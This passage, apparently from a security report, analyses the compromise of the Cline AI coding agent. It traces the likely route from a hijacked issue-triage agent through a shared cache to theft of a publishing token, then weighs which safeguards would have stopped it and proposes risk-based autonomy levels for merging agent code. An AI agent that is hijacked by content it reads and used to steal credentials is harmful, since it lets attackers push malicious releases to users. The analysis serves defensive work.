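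Complete rotation means replacing every credential that an attacker might have taken and then confirming that the old ones no longer work. This can interrupt releases for a few hours, but Cline's mistake is good evidence that it's worth the trouble.

### Running the Cline chain through the safeguards

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the exact method of the token theft is still unconfirmed. The table is based on the likely route, from the hijacked issue agent through the shared cache to the nightly release job.

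| Safeguard | Would it have stopped the attack? |
|---|---|
| Reading agent without a shell | Yes, at the first step |
| Narrow GitHub token | No, Cline already had one |
| No secrets in the agent's environment | No, the publishing token was in another workflow |
| Sandbox with a site list | Perhaps, if it also blocked access to the cache |
| Protected workflow and instruction files | No, the attack didn't need to change them |
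| Review, fresh approval, tests and a cap on rounds | No, there was no pull request |
| Release job without the shared cache | Yes, before the theft |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Yes, for a release two weeks after the theft |
| Signed release records | No, unless registries or users rejected unsigned versions |
| Staged release by Cline | No, the token bypassed Cline's own release process |
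| Complete rotation | Yes, up to eight days before the release |

The sandbox result is uncertain because the script could have come from an attacker's copy of the repository on GitHub, a site that most projects would have to allow.

Four safeguards would have helped, and each blocks a different step of the attack, so Cline could have made a mistake with one and still prevented the release. No safeguard at the merge would have helped, so a team that put all its effort into reviewing pull requests would have missed the attack.

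OWASP advises blocking packages that are too new. If users had also delayed new versions of existing packages by a day, they would have avoided version 2.3.0, which Cline deprecated after eight hours. Such a delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless the team allows exceptions. StepSecurity, which sells a product that watches for unusual releases, says it flagged the version 14 minutes after publication. If the roughly 4,000 downloads were spread evenly over the eight hours, only about 120 had happened by then. However, someone has to act on a warning, because it doesn't remove the package.

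### A bad fix without an attacker

Suppose nobody attacks the upload library. The scanner raises a correct alert, and the fix agent adds a check to the web form but not to the archive route. The token, sandbox and protected files all work as intended but don't prevent the error, because the agent edited only the file it was supposed to edit. Isolation keeps the mistake from spreading to other repositories, but it was unlikely to spread anyway.

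The handoff record might even have caused the error. Its "route" field was set to "web form", so the fix agent may have looked only at the web form. A record should describe where someone saw the problem without limiting where the agent searches for the cause.

The best chance of catching the mistake is before the merge. Someone who tries the exploit through every route would find it, and so might a reviewer who knows that archives use the same code. A staged release probably wouldn't reveal it. A staged release would have helped if the agent had instead rejected ordinary file names, because early users would soon have complained and a quick revert would have limited the damage.

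### Speed and autonomy by risk

The objection that these controls remove the speed that justified automation applies mostly to human approval. Narrow tokens, structured records and separate caches take work to set up, but afterwards they add little time to each fix.

Published advice differs on how much human approval a project needs. OWASP tells teams to deploy AI-generated code only after a person has reviewed and approved it. AWS would let automated checks approve some low-risk changes, because people who have to approve everything start approving by reflex. AWS sells coding agents, so it has an interest in faster merging, but the company that He and colleagues studied faced the same pressure.

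The UK Government's *AI coding assistants for developers in HMG* warns that banning or delaying AI coding tools can lead staff to use them without permission. A rule gives no protection when developers evade it, which is a reason to offer an approved tool but not to let it merge code unattended.

Setting autonomy by risk is a reasonable compromise. The upload library could use these levels:

| Change | Before the merge |
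|---|---|
| Documentation and formatting | Automated checks |
| Ordinary code with good tests | A review agent on another model, then a human approval |
| Path checks and login code | Exploit variants, then a careful reading by a specialist |
| Workflows, instruction files and release scripts | The agent may suggest a change, but a person makes it |

Suppose agents open 100 pull requests a week. Reading each for ten minutes takes almost 17 hours. If 60 need only automated checks, 30 get ten minutes and the ten sensitive ones get half an hour, the total falls to ten hours, even though reviewers spend three times as long on each sensitive change.

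File paths are an imperfect measure of risk. A documentation page can contain an installation command that readers will copy, and an attacker who knows the rules will aim for the least protected files. A person should therefore also read a random sample of the changes that merge automatically.

The six agencies would allow less autonomy than AWS. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude most security fixes if taken literally. Cybersecurity Dive quotes their advice to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains." The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in July that organisations should start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges.

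A good record should come before that expansion, but a short one proves little. If 3% of an agent's fixes were bad, the chance of seeing none in the first 100 would still be

0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.05,

or about 5%, even if people noticed every bad fix. Hidden flaws make a clean record more likely and less informative. A team can learn more by planting known bad fixes among the real ones in a test copy of the project and counting how many its checks catch.
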